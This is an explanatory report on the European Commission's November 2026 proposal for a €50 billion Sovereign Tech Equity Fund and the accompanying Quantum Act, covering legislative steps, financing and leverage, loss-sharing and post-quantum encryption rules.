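# The EU's planned €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum computing

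## What the Commission announced on 25 November 2026

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), plans to create the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) to buy stakes in European companies working on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other technologies that the EU deems critical. The Commission announced the plan on 25 November 2026 together with the Quantum Act, a draft EU law on quantum technology that also contains the fund's legal basis. The fund has a target size of €50 billion, much of which would have to come from private investors. As of early December 2026, no public budget included money for it.

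### The day of the announcement

The Financial Times, citing two officials, first reported that Brussels was weighing a fund that would take direct stakes in technology companies, and the Commission confirmed the plan a few hours later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. A Commission official had briefed reporters anonymously before the launch, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*.

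The EU's commissioners adopted the draft Quantum Act at their weekly meeting the same day, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, then presented it in Strasbourg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry*). Virkkunen told reporters that the fund would extend beyond quantum to all critical technologies, explaining that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance."

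Many of the headlines made the €50 billion sound firmer than Virkkunen did. She described it as the fund's targeted scale, according to a Reuters report relayed by GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026). HedgeCo Insights' *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on Politico, reports that she also called it a "starting point". The two descriptions differ slightly, since a fund may fall short of a target but should grow from a starting point, but neither commits anyone to pay. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique was more careful than most. Its *Quantum Act* (2026) attributes the €50 billion to the Financial Times and Reuters and adds that there is no official amount.

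### Where the two proposals came from

The fund was first announced that day, but the Act was already expected. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated five days before the launch, traces the Act's history. In December 2023, the 27 member states signed a declaration whose "ultimate aim" was to make the EU the "quantum valley of the world". In January 2025, the Commission promised a quantum strategy and a quantum law as part of a wider programme to make the EU more competitive. It published the strategy in July 2025. The Commission then asked for public comments on the planned law in its *Call for evidence for an impact assessment*, which described the Act as the main legislative follow-up to the strategy and gave the second half of 2026 as the likely date.

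The case for the Act starts from the fact that Europe's quantum start-ups attract little private money despite the region's strong research. Stanciuc writes that Europe leads the world in scientific papers on quantum technology and hosts a third of all quantum start-ups, yet those start-ups drew only 5% of global private funding, while American ones drew 50%. The European Parliament briefing ranks the combined public investment of the EU and its member states second only to China's. The shortfall the Commission wants to close is therefore in private funding, which helps explain why it is proposing a fund that invests alongside private investors rather than a larger research programme.

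According to the same briefing, the Commission had considered three options for investment in quantum companies: leaving it to private finance, using national and EU money for a limited expansion of pilot production lines, or designing dedicated EU tools that combine EU and national funding for strategic projects. The briefing calls the third option the most ambitious. The fund resembles that option but covers a much wider range of technologies. The Act, as quoted by HedgeCo Insights, promises "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF". The Commission's published answers to common questions, as summarised by GeekRadar, list chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology among the fund's other potential uses. Quantum companies would therefore have to share the fund with companies in other fields, even though its basis would be a law about quantum technology.

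### What exists so far

According to GeekRadar, the draft law, if passed, would allow the EU to take a stake in the fund alongside national governments and other public or private investors. The European Commission's notice that day, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, states only that the proposal "lays the groundwork" for the fund. The Commission intends to establish the fund "swiftly" with the member states and the European Investment Bank Group, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026). The European Investment Bank belongs to the member states, lends long-term money to projects that serve EU policy, and has a subsidiary that invests in venture capital funds.

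The fund does not exist yet. It has no budget, no manager and no date from which companies could apply. It has not reached any of the stages already completed by the EU's smaller Scaleup Europe Fund, which buys stakes in growing technology companies and has a target of €5 billion, a tenth of the new fund's. The Commission completed the final legal steps for the smaller fund on 4 August 2026 (European Commission, *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). By then it had founding investors, including the Danish investment company Novo Holdings and Denmark's state export and investment fund, according to the Commission's page about the fund. Its manager is the private equity firm EQT, and it made its first investments this autumn, beginning with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, Stanciuc reports.

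The fund is easily confused with the "EU Sovereign Tech Fund", a separate proposal modelled on a German programme. That proposal would pay programmers to maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, and on which much commercial and government computing depends. It would not buy shares in companies or expect a financial return. Both names include "sovereign" because supporters of both ideas worry about Europe's dependence on technology that others control, but a decision on one does not determine what happens to the other.

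### Who decides

The Commission alone drafts most EU laws, but it cannot pass them. The Quantum Act now goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each can amend the draft, and it becomes law only when both approve the same text. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can therefore block the Act. The Commission proposed it as a regulation, which applies in every member state without separate national laws.

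The Quantum Act would enter into force in the middle of 2028 if it moved at the pace of the European Chips Act, an earlier law to support a strategic industry. The Chips Act took about nineteen months from the Commission's proposal in February 2022 to its entry into force in September 2023. The Parliament and the Council can move faster when they agree.

Money follows a different route. The EU plans its spending in a seven-year budget, the multiannual financial framework, and the next one runs from 2028 to 2034. All 27 governments must agree to it, and the Parliament must give its consent, so here one government can hold up the rest. National leaders discussed that budget at a summit in the same week as the announcement, and the size of the fund hinges on the result, HedgeCo Insights reports. (The leaders' summit bears the name European Council, which is easy to mix up with the Council of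 ministers that votes on laws.)

The Parliament and the Council could adopt the Act with its legal basis for the fund intact, but the fund could still receive little money to invest from the EU budget. National governments and the European Investment Bank could contribute from their own resources, but they too would have to decide to do so. The €50 billion also depends on private investors, who are not obliged to contribute.

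### How a fund of this kind invests

The fund would mainly provide equity, which means investing in companies in exchange for part-ownership. Suppose an AI company worth €4 billion needs another €1 billion for computing equipment. It issues €1 billion of new shares, which brings its value to €5 billion. If the fund buys €700 million of those shares and other investors buy the remaining €300 million, the fund owns 14% of the company. That 14% is its equity stake, and the €700 million is its ticket, the amount it invests in one company in one deal.

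Unlike with a loan, the company never has to repay the €700 million. If it grows to be worth €20 billion without issuing more shares, the fund's stake will be worth €2.8 billion. If the company fails, the fund may lose its whole investment. When the investor is public, taxpayers share in any gain or loss.

Now suppose that €100 million of the fund's €700 million came from public budgets and €600 million from private investors. The leverage, meaning the private money raised for each euro of public money, is then six to one. If the other €300 million in the deal was also private, counting it would raise the leverage to nine to one, even though the public contribution is the same.

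The example describes late-stage capital. A young company usually raises money in rounds, first small sums to build a prototype and then larger ones to find customers. A company that has passed these phases and wants to expand is called a scale-up, and late-stage capital is the large investment it needs for factories, equipment or entry into foreign markets. The EU already supports companies before and during this phase. The European Innovation Council, an EU programme for risky new technology, offers tickets (single investments) of up to €30 million, and the Scaleup Europe Fund goes up to €300 million, according to HedgeCo Insights. A Commission official told reporters that the EU lacks "larger tickets aimed to finance our strategic companies". This implies that the new fund would make single investments of more than €300 million, large enough that one company's failure would be a noticeable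 loss even for a very large fund.

### Quantum technology and how mature it is

Quantum technology exploits the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales. Quantum sensing uses it to measure things such as time, gravity or magnetic fields, and has the longest record of practical use. Navigation satellites have carried atomic clocks for decades, and companies sell gravity meters that track falling clouds of atoms. Quantum communication sends data in states of light that an eavesdropper cannot read without disturbing them. Companies sell equipment that exchanges encryption keys this way, but optical fibre absorbs the light over long distances, and the devices that would extend the range without weakening the protection are still experimental. Quantum computing is the furthest from broad use. An ordinary computer works on bits, each either 0 or 1, while the quantum equivalent, a qubit,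 can be in a combination of both. A quantum program manipulates many qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and the right one becomes likely. For a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules or finding the factors of very large numbers, this should take far fewer steps than the known methods for ordinary computers. Companies already build quantum computers and rent out time on them, but their qubits are error-prone.

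The Commission wants to hold funding competitions, or "Grand Challenges", for major unsolved engineering problems. EUbusiness gives two examples: quantum computers that keep working when errors occur, and navigation devices that need no satellite signal. Even in sensing, some of the most attractive products, such as these navigation devices, do not exist in a form that customers can rely on.

Some of the most widely used encryption is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could, so a law to promote quantum technology also contains rules to defend against it. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, encryption that withstands attack by quantum computers. It can run on conventional machines, as GeekRadar explains, so a public office may have to buy it long before the office has any use for a quantum computer.

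Virkkunen argued in Strasbourg that quantum technology is at a turning point, with the first products entering the market, and that today's spending will decide who builds the next wave of quantum computers. The claim about products is easy to accept for quantum sensing. Makers of quantum computers face a longer wait. They may need several rounds of capital, and nobody can say with confidence how many, before they can sell a machine that does useful work no ordinary computer can do. The Commission has such companies in mind when it proposes a fund that would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than the EU's existing schemes. Many AI companies already have paying customers and need money mostly for computing power, so a single fund for both would have to judge two quite different kinds of risk.

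## What the Quantum Act would do

The draft Quantum Act covers quantum computing, communication and sensing, along with supporting technologies and research facilities. The European Commission groups its measures into three pillars: research, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure. According to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal sets aside no money for research or for companies and leaves both to the EU's next seven-year budget. Much of the Act would therefore create bodies, labels and competitions whose size nobody yet knows. The main exception is its rules on what public bodies may buy, which would apply whatever the budget.

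### Origins and legal basis

The European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025) followed the member states' 2023 declaration and announced the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, the strategy had five priorities: research, infrastructure, the network of quantum companies and institutes, space and dual-use (civilian and military) technology, and skills. The Commission planned to handle skills mostly outside the Act, for example through a European degree in quantum technologies.

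In October 2025 the Commission was aiming to propose the Quantum Act in about June 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Turning science into entrepreneurship to create Europe’s ‘Quantum Valley’*. As late as September 2026 an official warned that internal delays could push the proposal into 2027, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*.

In its call for evidence, the European Commission named three articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the planned legal basis. Articles 180 and 184 concern research. Article 173(3) lets the EU support national industrial policy, but measures under it may not harmonise national laws. That limit allows grants, hubs and competitions, but binding rules on public tenders would probably need a further basis such as Article 114, which concerns the single market and is also part of the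 legal basis for the European Chips Act.

The call also described several policy options for each pillar, from no change to much closer EU involvement. The Commission said at the time that it had no preference. A year later it proposed something close to the most ambitious option in all three pillars.

### One framework for national research programmes

Stanciuc reports that European governments have announced €8.6 billion in public funding for quantum research, compared with €5.3 billion in the United States. But the Commission complains that national and EU programmes duplicate one another and lose time as a result. France, for instance, has backed its own quantum companies with €500 million.

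The proposed Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would bring EU and national programmes together. Governments would align their strategies with common priorities, according to Le Monde Informatique. A Quantum Strategy Board of the Commission and the member states would coordinate the work, and a European Quantum Alliance would bring in companies and universities, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026).

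It is less clear how tightly this would bind a government. The stronger of the two research options in the call for evidence was a single EU framework "with binding objectives". But the EU does not control national budgets, so a government can align its strategy on paper and still spend its own research money much as before. The EU has more influence over work it helps fund.

That may be one reason why the Commission wants the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to run the initiative. EuroHPC is a legal and funding body through which the EU and participating countries jointly pay for public supercomputers. It has bought six quantum computers, helped pay for two more, and plans another two in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). A country that wants to host such a machine normally has to contribute to its cost and accept common terms of access. A shared programme with similar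 conditions would give the EU more practical leverage over governments than a strategy document does.

The Act would widen EuroHPC's role considerably, because sensing and communication lie outside its core work. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of digital technology companies, suggested in its reply to the call for evidence that other joint undertakings could complement EuroHPC. The Chips Joint Undertaking, for example, could focus on quantum chips, supply chains and the move to industrial production.

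EuroHPC would also fund the Grand Challenges, the competitions to solve major engineering problems. One of the Commission's examples, a quantum computer that keeps working when errors occur, shows why it wants to concentrate money on a few such problems. The usual approach is to spread one unit of information over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors while it calculates. Depending on the hardware, one reliable qubit may require hundreds of error-prone ones. A company that improves its qubits a little still has to work out the wiring, cooling and control of a far larger machine, and few laboratories can work on all of those at once.

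A network of research institutes would let scientists use one another's facilities, and the EU would build shared infrastructure for researchers and companies, including quantum computers, simulators and quantum-enhanced medical imaging. The EU and its member states invested more than €11 billion in quantum technology in the five years before the 2025 strategy, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The main EU sources of that money, Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme, are part of the budget that ends in 2027. The EU has not yet agreed the programmes that would pay for the new network and infrastructure.

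### Hubs, centres and strategic projects

The industry pillar is for companies that have a working device but not yet a product. GeekRadar gives the example of a small company that has built a very sensitive instrument. The company's measurements prove that the instrument works in its own lab, but a buyer may want the result repeated at a facility it trusts, and nobody may finance a production run until then. The buyer also needs to know who will replace a component that fails years after delivery, and investment alone would not settle either matter.

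The Act would offer such a company engineering help, equipment and training through a small number of Quantum Technology and Innovation Hubs. It would also require at least one acceleration centre in each of the 27 member states. Specialist equipment is expensive, so it makes most sense to concentrate it in a few places, but governments tend to want facilities in their own countries. The Commission had listed uneven access across regions among the problems it wanted to solve, and a local centre could at least direct a company in Latvia or Portugal to the right hub abroad. If the budget is small, though, the centres could take money that the hubs need.

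Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026) reports that the draft also includes a common platform for access to quantum computers. Users could search it for European quantum computers and for simulators, which let researchers check a program before using scarce time on a real machine. GeekRadar points out that users who find a machine in a directory would still be subject to the facility's rules for allocating time. EuroHPC already accepts applications for test and development time on its quantum computers year-round and evaluates them monthly, so the platform's main benefit may be convenience, unless it also gives users access to more machines.

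Manufacturing is harder to support. Before anyone builds a factory, companies need pilot lines, which are small production lines where they learn to make a device reliably. Before the proposal appeared, the law firm CMS expected the Act to encourage governments, companies and investors to fund such lines, according to its summary *Securing Europe’s digital future*. The finished proposal includes a path from pilot lines to full-scale quantum foundries, according to IO+'s *EU Quantum Act* (2026), an article by the site's AI news editor.

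Stanciuc writes that a market-ready project could become a "strategic project", which would give it easier access to EU funding for larger-scale production. According to the call for evidence, a strategic project could combine EU and national money and might carry a "seal" from the European Competitiveness Fund, a planned programme in the next EU budget. Horizon Europe already has a comparable label, the Seal of Excellence, for proposals that evaluators rate highly but the programme cannot afford. National or regional authorities can then fund these proposals without repeating the whole evaluation.

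Combined funding would matter for a quantum factory because one government may be unwilling to pay for it alone, and because national subsidies to companies normally need the Commission's approval under EU state-aid rules. The call had also raised the possibility of faster permits for facilities such as clean rooms, but Stanciuc's account of the finished proposal mentions only the funding. Selected strategic projects would be open only to companies under EU control or others that meet strict conditions, according to the introduction to *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026). It is a set of expert statements that Science Media Center Germany, a service for journalists, collected the day after the launch.

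The Act would regulate how public bodies buy quantum technology, but it would not oblige them to buy a quantum computer, even from a company with strategic status. They would have to consider supply, compatibility with other systems and support over a machine's lifetime, and with some exceptions they could buy only from EU-controlled companies. The European Quantum Industry Consortium, which represents the sector, wants public bodies to commit €300 million to €500 million to purchases within six months of the Act entering into force, and €7.7 billion to €12.3 billion over five years, IO+ reports.

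### Monitoring the supply chain

Some quantum computers work only within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and others need extremely stable lasers to hold and control single atoms. In its call for evidence, the Commission listed cooling equipment, lasers, control electronics and specialised materials as critical supplies that Europe gets largely from foreign companies. It said that nobody monitored these dependencies systematically, and that the EU's rules on foreign investment and exports were too poorly coordinated to stop important know-how from leaking abroad.

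Under the Act, the Commission and the member states would jointly monitor quantum supply chains, identify critical suppliers and components, and try to reduce the risks. According to the call for evidence, national authorities might share data and use a common method to look for choke points, meaning parts that only one or two companies can supply. They could then respond with stockpiles, technical standards or a search for other suppliers. The Commission could also require that certain critical parts come only from EU-controlled companies.

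Monitoring costs little compared with a factory, and a government that learns early about a choke point has more time to act, but someone still has to pay for the alternative. At a conference in Dublin on 30 November, Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish research funder, asked for more attention to quantum materials, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*. Europe does not produce several of these materials, so monitoring them would mainly confirm a dependence that the industry already knows about.

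### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Most public bodies would notice the Act's encryption duties first. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Information that must stay secret for decades, such as medical records or diplomatic messages, is therefore at risk before any such computer exists. Switching to post-quantum cryptography protects only data encrypted after the switch.

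The EU already has a timetable for the switch to post-quantum encryption. The Commission recommended a coordinated transition in 2024, and in June 2025 the member states published a non-binding roadmap with the Commission's support. Every country should start by the end of 2026, protect its high-risk systems by the end of 2030, and switch as many of the remaining systems as feasible by the end of 2035. In its reply to the call for evidence, DIGITALEUROPE asked for concrete targets, deadlines and funding plans for moving sensitive data to the new encryption.

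The Act would turn part of this into law through public purchasing. The rule would cover certain digital purchases by public administrations subject to NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. They would have to include post-quantum requirements in tenders begun at least six months after the Act enters into force, GeekRadar reports. NIS2 covers central government but lets member states decide whether to include local authorities, so the rule might not apply to all of them.

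IO+ describes a wider group of buyers than GeekRadar does, including public bodies in financial services and critical infrastructure. The difference matters for a public hospital, for example, which NIS2 covers as a healthcare provider and not as a public administration. GeekRadar's description is safer to rely on because it draws on the Commission's published answers and distinguishes more carefully between kinds of buyer.

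Where no suitable product exists, the Commission envisages a documented migration plan instead. Some exception is hard to avoid because post-quantum keys and signatures are often larger than those they replace, and small devices such as smart cards or industrial controllers may lack the memory for them. But the exception is also the easiest way to put off the upgrade. Whether it leads to long delays will depend largely on who checks the plans and whether each plan must name a date and a person responsible.

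If the Act takes as long to pass as the Chips Act did, it will enter into force in mid-2028 and the tender rule will apply from about the end of that year, two years after member states should have begun their transition under the roadmap. A ministry that opened a tender in the autumn of 2028 could still buy equipment without post-quantum protection, and might then have to upgrade it by the end of 2030 if the system counts as high-risk.

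The dates for existing systems may therefore matter more than the tender rule. IO+ presents 2030 and 2035 as deadlines for member states to complete the transition, and Science Media Center's introduction also mentions deadlines in the draft for adapting national infrastructure and security. If Parliament and Council adopt binding dates, governments will have to replace encryption in systems they bought years ago, which is a much larger job than writing new requirements into tenders. Suppliers face several timetables in any case. *How PQC Migration Differs Around the World in 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the transition is diverging between the United States, Europe, the Gulf and Asia, and a company that sells in all of them may have to prepare for the earliest deadline.

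Moving early is also risky, because a post-quantum algorithm can turn out to be weak. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for the American standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A careful buyer would therefore ask for equipment whose algorithm can be changed without replacing the rest.

IO+ reports that the Act would also give strategic status to the European Quantum Communication Infrastructure, a planned network that would exchange encryption keys by quantum communication. The target date for connecting its parts is 2031. The network could add protection for sensitive government traffic, but it needs special equipment at both ends, so it cannot replace post-quantum cryptography on ordinary phones and computers.

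### Criticism from researchers

Matthias Kettemann, a law professor who heads the Quantum Ethics Lab at the University of Innsbruck, calls the Act an important step but finds it too narrowly concerned with industry and security. In his contribution to a set of statements with colleagues, he argues that the Commission missed an opportunity to set out ethical principles while most applications are still in development. He says society only partly managed to deal with the consequences of social media and AI before the technology had spread. He also wanted a European vision for international rules on quantum technology, because he considers a say in those rules part of tech sovereignty. He welcomes the Commission's decision to treat the move to post-quantum cryptography as a strategic task.

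According to the Science Media Center's introduction, the draft contains few provisions on standards, safety or prohibited practices, although quantum computers could break encryption and armies could use quantum sensors. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, restricts some uses of a technology that was already on the market. For quantum technology, the Commission chose to focus on industrial support. In a 2025 proposal on Futurium, a Commission website for policy discussion, the legal scholar Mauritz Kop had recommended combining industrial support in the style of the Chips Act with the kind of product rules that the EU applies to machinery and toys. Under his proposal, technical standards would have been the main way to build democratic values into the technology.

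The Commission would probably answer that the rest would be premature. When it prepared the Act, it consulted selected experts, companies and authorities instead of the general public, citing the "highly technical and pre-commercial nature of the initiative". It could add that its 2025 strategy addressed ethical issues, as Bird & Bird notes, and that research projects funded by Horizon Europe already go through an ethics review.

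Kettemann and the Commission both start from the fact that the technology is immature, but they draw opposite conclusions. The Commission has the better case on detailed product rules, which it opposes, because nobody knows which products will succeed or how people will misuse them. Its case against any general principles is weaker. Such principles might change little by themselves, and Kettemann does not say how his would bind anyone, but the Act would give the EU an obvious way to put them into effect. Parliament and Council could attach conditions to Grand Challenge money or to strategic status, for instance on the military use of sensors, without regulating products that do not yet exist.

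## How the fund would be financed and invest

The Commission has not published a full design for the fund, and some reported details are better supported than others. The leverage ratio came from one of the two officials behind the Financial Times report, according to *FT* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The 2028 start date has weaker support because *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) and IO+ both give it without naming an official.

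| Feature | What has emerged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU participation | The EU could own part of the fund, alongside governments and other investors | Legal text, in GeekRadar's summary |
| Quantum investments | Equity for strategic companies and projects | Legal text, in HedgeCo Insights' quotation |
| Other sectors | Chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology | Official statement, via GeekRadar |
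| Public partners | Member states and the European Investment Bank Group | Official statement, via Xinhua |
| Target size | €50 billion | Official statement by Virkkunen |
| Ticket size | Larger than the €300 million now available | Anonymous briefing, via HedgeCo Insights |
| Leverage | Up to €6 for each euro invested | Anonymous briefing, via Kommersant |
| Start | 2028 | Press reports by Gupta and IO+ |

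### What the Act would allow

The EU can generally spend money only where a law authorises it, so the Commission needs a legal act before it can buy into an investment fund. The clause in the Quantum Act would allow the Commission to buy a stake but not require it to. The EU already has a similar investment, a stake of about 30% in the European Investment Fund, the European Investment Bank's venture capital subsidiary.

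The passage that HedgeCo Insights quotes from the Act mentions only quantum companies and projects. Investments in AI or biotechnology companies might therefore need a basis elsewhere in EU law, unless another clause of the Act covers them or the Parliament and the Council widen the wording. The law that would create the European Competitiveness Fund could be one such basis, since the Commission wants that programme to be able to buy equity as well as give grants, loans and guarantees.

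### Who would contribute

HedgeCo Insights reports that an anonymous official described public money "as a catalyst to crowd in private capital", meaning to attract private investment that would not otherwise come. The Financial Times was told that EU funds would provide the seed capital and other investors would follow, according to Kommersant.

The EU's contribution depends on its next budget and the rules of the programmes concerned, the Commission said, according to Xinhua. The rules matter because the EU can support an investment without paying for all of it upfront. Under a guarantee, the European Investment Bank or another institution invests its own money and the EU promises to cover some of the losses. InvestEU, the current programme of this kind, sets aside 40% of the amount it guarantees. At that rate, a €7 billion guarantee would tie up €2.8 billion. The guarantee would be easier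 to fit into a tight budget, but the EU would have to pay the remaining €4.2 billion if losses were large enough.

In March, the think tank CEPS (2026) called for an "EU Quantum Sovereign Fund" that would serve only quantum technology and operate within the existing InvestEU programme. The Commission instead chose a separate fund for many technologies, which can grow larger but needs its own investors, manager and rules.

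National governments could pay in directly or through public investment banks such as France's Bpifrance and Germany's KfW. One precedent is the €3.75 billion fund of funds for late-stage companies, which Stanciuc dates to 2023 and which Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium set up with the European Investment Bank Group. That fund puts money into private funds whose managers choose companies, whereas the new fund would buy stakes itself. Buying stakes directly would make it easier to see which countries' companies benefit, so a government with few large technology companies at home may hesitate to pay.

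The European Investment Bank borrows cheaply because it has a top credit rating, and large losses on shares could threaten that rating. Much of its riskier investment therefore relies on money or guarantees from the EU and national governments. If its contribution to the new fund worked the same way, the EU budget would guarantee part of it.

Private contributors could include pension funds, insurers and foundations. These investors usually commit money to a fund for ten years or more and pay it in stages as the manager finds companies to invest in. A fund can start operating once its first investors have signed and admit others later. The new fund could therefore open with a fraction of €50 billion, and its early size would be weak evidence of whether it will reach the target.

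### When it could start

IO+ expects the fund to open in January 2028, when the seven-year budget that would supply the EU's share begins. That makes the date more plausible than the one IO+ gives for the Act's tender rule on post-quantum encryption, which is 15 June 2027, six months after the Act enters into force. To meet that date, the Act would have to be law by mid-December 2026, three weeks after the Commission proposed it, which is impossible in practice.

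If the Act moved at the pace of the Chips Act, it would enter into force only in mid-2028. To open in January, the fund would need a faster law, another legal basis for the EU's share, or enough money from governments, the European Investment Bank and private investors to begin without the EU. The Commission has promised more details for February 2027. The Parliament and the Council will probably still be early in their work on the Act then, so they could write some of those details into the law or change them.

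### Why officials want larger tickets

If a chip company needed €900 million for a factory, it would still have to find €570 million even after the European Innovation Council invested its maximum of €30 million and the Scaleup Europe Fund its €300 million. Investors in such a round usually wait for a lead investor, which examines the company, negotiates the share price and invests the most. If only an American fund can invest enough to lead the round, the lead investor is likely to be American. A European fund able to invest €500 million could lead the round instead.

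European money sometimes fills this gap already. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral for about 11% of its shares. But ASML is an industrial company with its own reasons to invest, and few European companies in other fields have a customer or supplier that rich.

Officials have not given an upper limit for the new fund's individual investments. The Scaleup Europe Fund limits each investment to 6% of its €5 billion target, so that one failure cannot ruin it. The same proportion of €50 billion would be €3 billion. The Commission hopes to expand the Scaleup Europe Fund to €25 billion, Stanciuc reports. At 6%, its largest investment would then be €1.5 billion, and the two funds could compete for the same deals. The gap officials describe exists under the current limits, but expanding the existing fund could close much of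 it.

At €500 million each, €50 billion would pay for only 100 investments, and fewer if the manager kept some money back for companies that needed more later. An investor that pays €500 million for 20% of a company values it at €2.5 billion. Few young European technology companies are worth that much, and most quantum companies are worth far less. The EU's quantum start-ups raised about €1.1 billion in total in 2025, according to Stanciuc, so two investments of this size would nearly match their fundraising for the year. Unless the fund also makes smaller investments, most of its early money would probably go to AI and chip companies.

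### How much of the €50 billion would be public

If private investors put in *k* euros for each public euro, a €50 billion fund needs 50/(1 + *k*) billion euros of public money.

| Private euros per public euro (*k*) | Public share | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | €7.1 billion | €42.9 billion |
| 5 | €8.3 billion | €41.7 billion |
| 4 | €10 billion | €40 billion |
| 1 | €25 billion | €25 billion |

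Gupta calculates that if private investors put in six euros for every public euro, the public share would be about €7 billion. Over a seven-year budget, the EU, the governments and the European Investment Bank would together contribute roughly €1 billion a year. If private investors put in four euros instead of six, the public contributors would have to pay 40% more to keep the fund at €50 billion.

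According to Kommersant, the official quoted by the Financial Times spoke of mobilising "up to" six euros. If that means at most six private euros for each public one, public contributors would have to provide at least €7.1 billion of the €50 billion. The phrase could also mean six euros in total, five private and one public, which would raise the minimum public share to €8.3 billion.

IO+ and Gupta both write of six private euros for each public one, but it is also unclear whose money counts as the one euro. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs its spending, measures leverage by dividing the financing that reaches the final recipients by the EU's own contribution. On that definition, money from governments and the European Investment Bank counts towards the six. If the EU paid €8.3 billion and the other public contributors €10 billion, private investors would supply the rest of the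 €50 billion, €31.7 billion, or about €1.70 for each public euro. The Commission could still report leverage of six, even though public bodies had paid more than a third of the total.

Sources also differ on what the €50 billion represents. HedgeCo Insights calls it the envisioned size of the fund, while IO+ writes that the fund is designed to "mobilize" €50 billion, which could include money that other investors put into the same companies outside the fund. In the extreme case, the fund would hold only the €7.1 billion of public money and supply a seventh of each deal. It would then invest €100 million in a €700 million deal, an amount the Scaleup Europe Fund can already afford. The larger investments that officials want therefore require either private money inside the fund or much more public money.

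### Who would bear the losses

A ratio of six to one would be easier to reach if public investors agreed to carry more than their share of the risk. If, for example, the fund invested €100 million of public money and €600 million of private money in a deal that lost half its value, the total loss would be €350 million. On equal terms, public and private investors would each lose half their money. If the public money were in a first-loss position, it would absorb losses before the private money did.

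| | Equal terms | Public money takes the first loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public loss | €50 million | €100 million |
| Private loss | €300 million | €250 million |

Taxpayers lose twice as much in the second case, and private investors still lose €250 million. The public money is only a seventh of the investment, so it can fully protect private investors only against losses of up to about 14%. If each side had put in €350 million, the same first-loss terms would have spared private investors any loss. To protect them against larger losses, the Commission would have to accept less private investment for each euro of public money.

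The result also depends on whether the fund applies the terms to each deal or to all its investments together. Suppose it makes ten such deals, with €1 billion of public money and €6 billion of private money in total. Five companies fail completely and the other five each rise in value by 60%. The fund loses €3.5 billion and gains €2.1 billion, a net loss of €1.4 billion. On equal terms, private investors would bear €1.2 billion of that loss. First-loss protection for each deal would not reduce their share, because all the public and private money in the failed companies is lost. Protection across the whole fund would reduce private investors' loss to €400 million, while the public contributors would lose their entire €1 billion.

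Officials could instead offer private investors more of the gains. If the €700 million in the first example doubled in value, the public share of the profit would be €100 million on equal terms. Capping it at €40 million would leave another €60 million for the private investors. Compared with equal terms, taxpayers would earn less if the investment succeeded but lose no more if it failed. HedgeCo Insights notes that private investors will watch how the fund splits returns, among other things. Officials have not said publicly which arrangement they prefer, so the six-to-one figure is hard to judge.

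### Undecided questions of control

IO+ reports that the Commission, the European Investment Bank, member states and private investors would all take part in governing the new fund, which leaves open who would have the final say over investments. In the Scaleup Europe Fund, EQT makes these decisions independently and on market terms. If private investors put in six euros for every public euro and votes were proportional to money, they would hold about 86% of the votes. They could then reject a company that the Commission considered strategic but that looked unprofitable. Public contributors could reserve a veto, or define which companies qualify and let a manager choose among them. More public intervention would make it harder to convince pension funds that their money is going to the best investments.

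As a shareholder, the fund could demand a seat on a company's board or vote only on major decisions. A young company may accept considerable oversight in return for €700 million, but its founders will want to know whether the fund represents investors or governments. A government might, for example, want a factory in a particular region when the company would do better to build elsewhere.

The fund aims to keep companies based in Europe, according to Kitson, but a minority stake would not guarantee that it could stop a foreign takeover. Investment agreements often let a majority of shareholders force the rest to sell. Under German company law, for instance, a holding of more than 25% can block a merger. In the example at the start of this account, the fund owned 14% of a company worth €5 billion, and a blocking stake would have cost at least €1.25 billion instead of €700 million. A contractual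 veto would be cheaper, although other investors might pay less for their shares if they knew the fund could refuse the highest bidder. Governments can already block some foreign takeovers on security grounds, so the fund may need a veto only where they are unable or unwilling to act.

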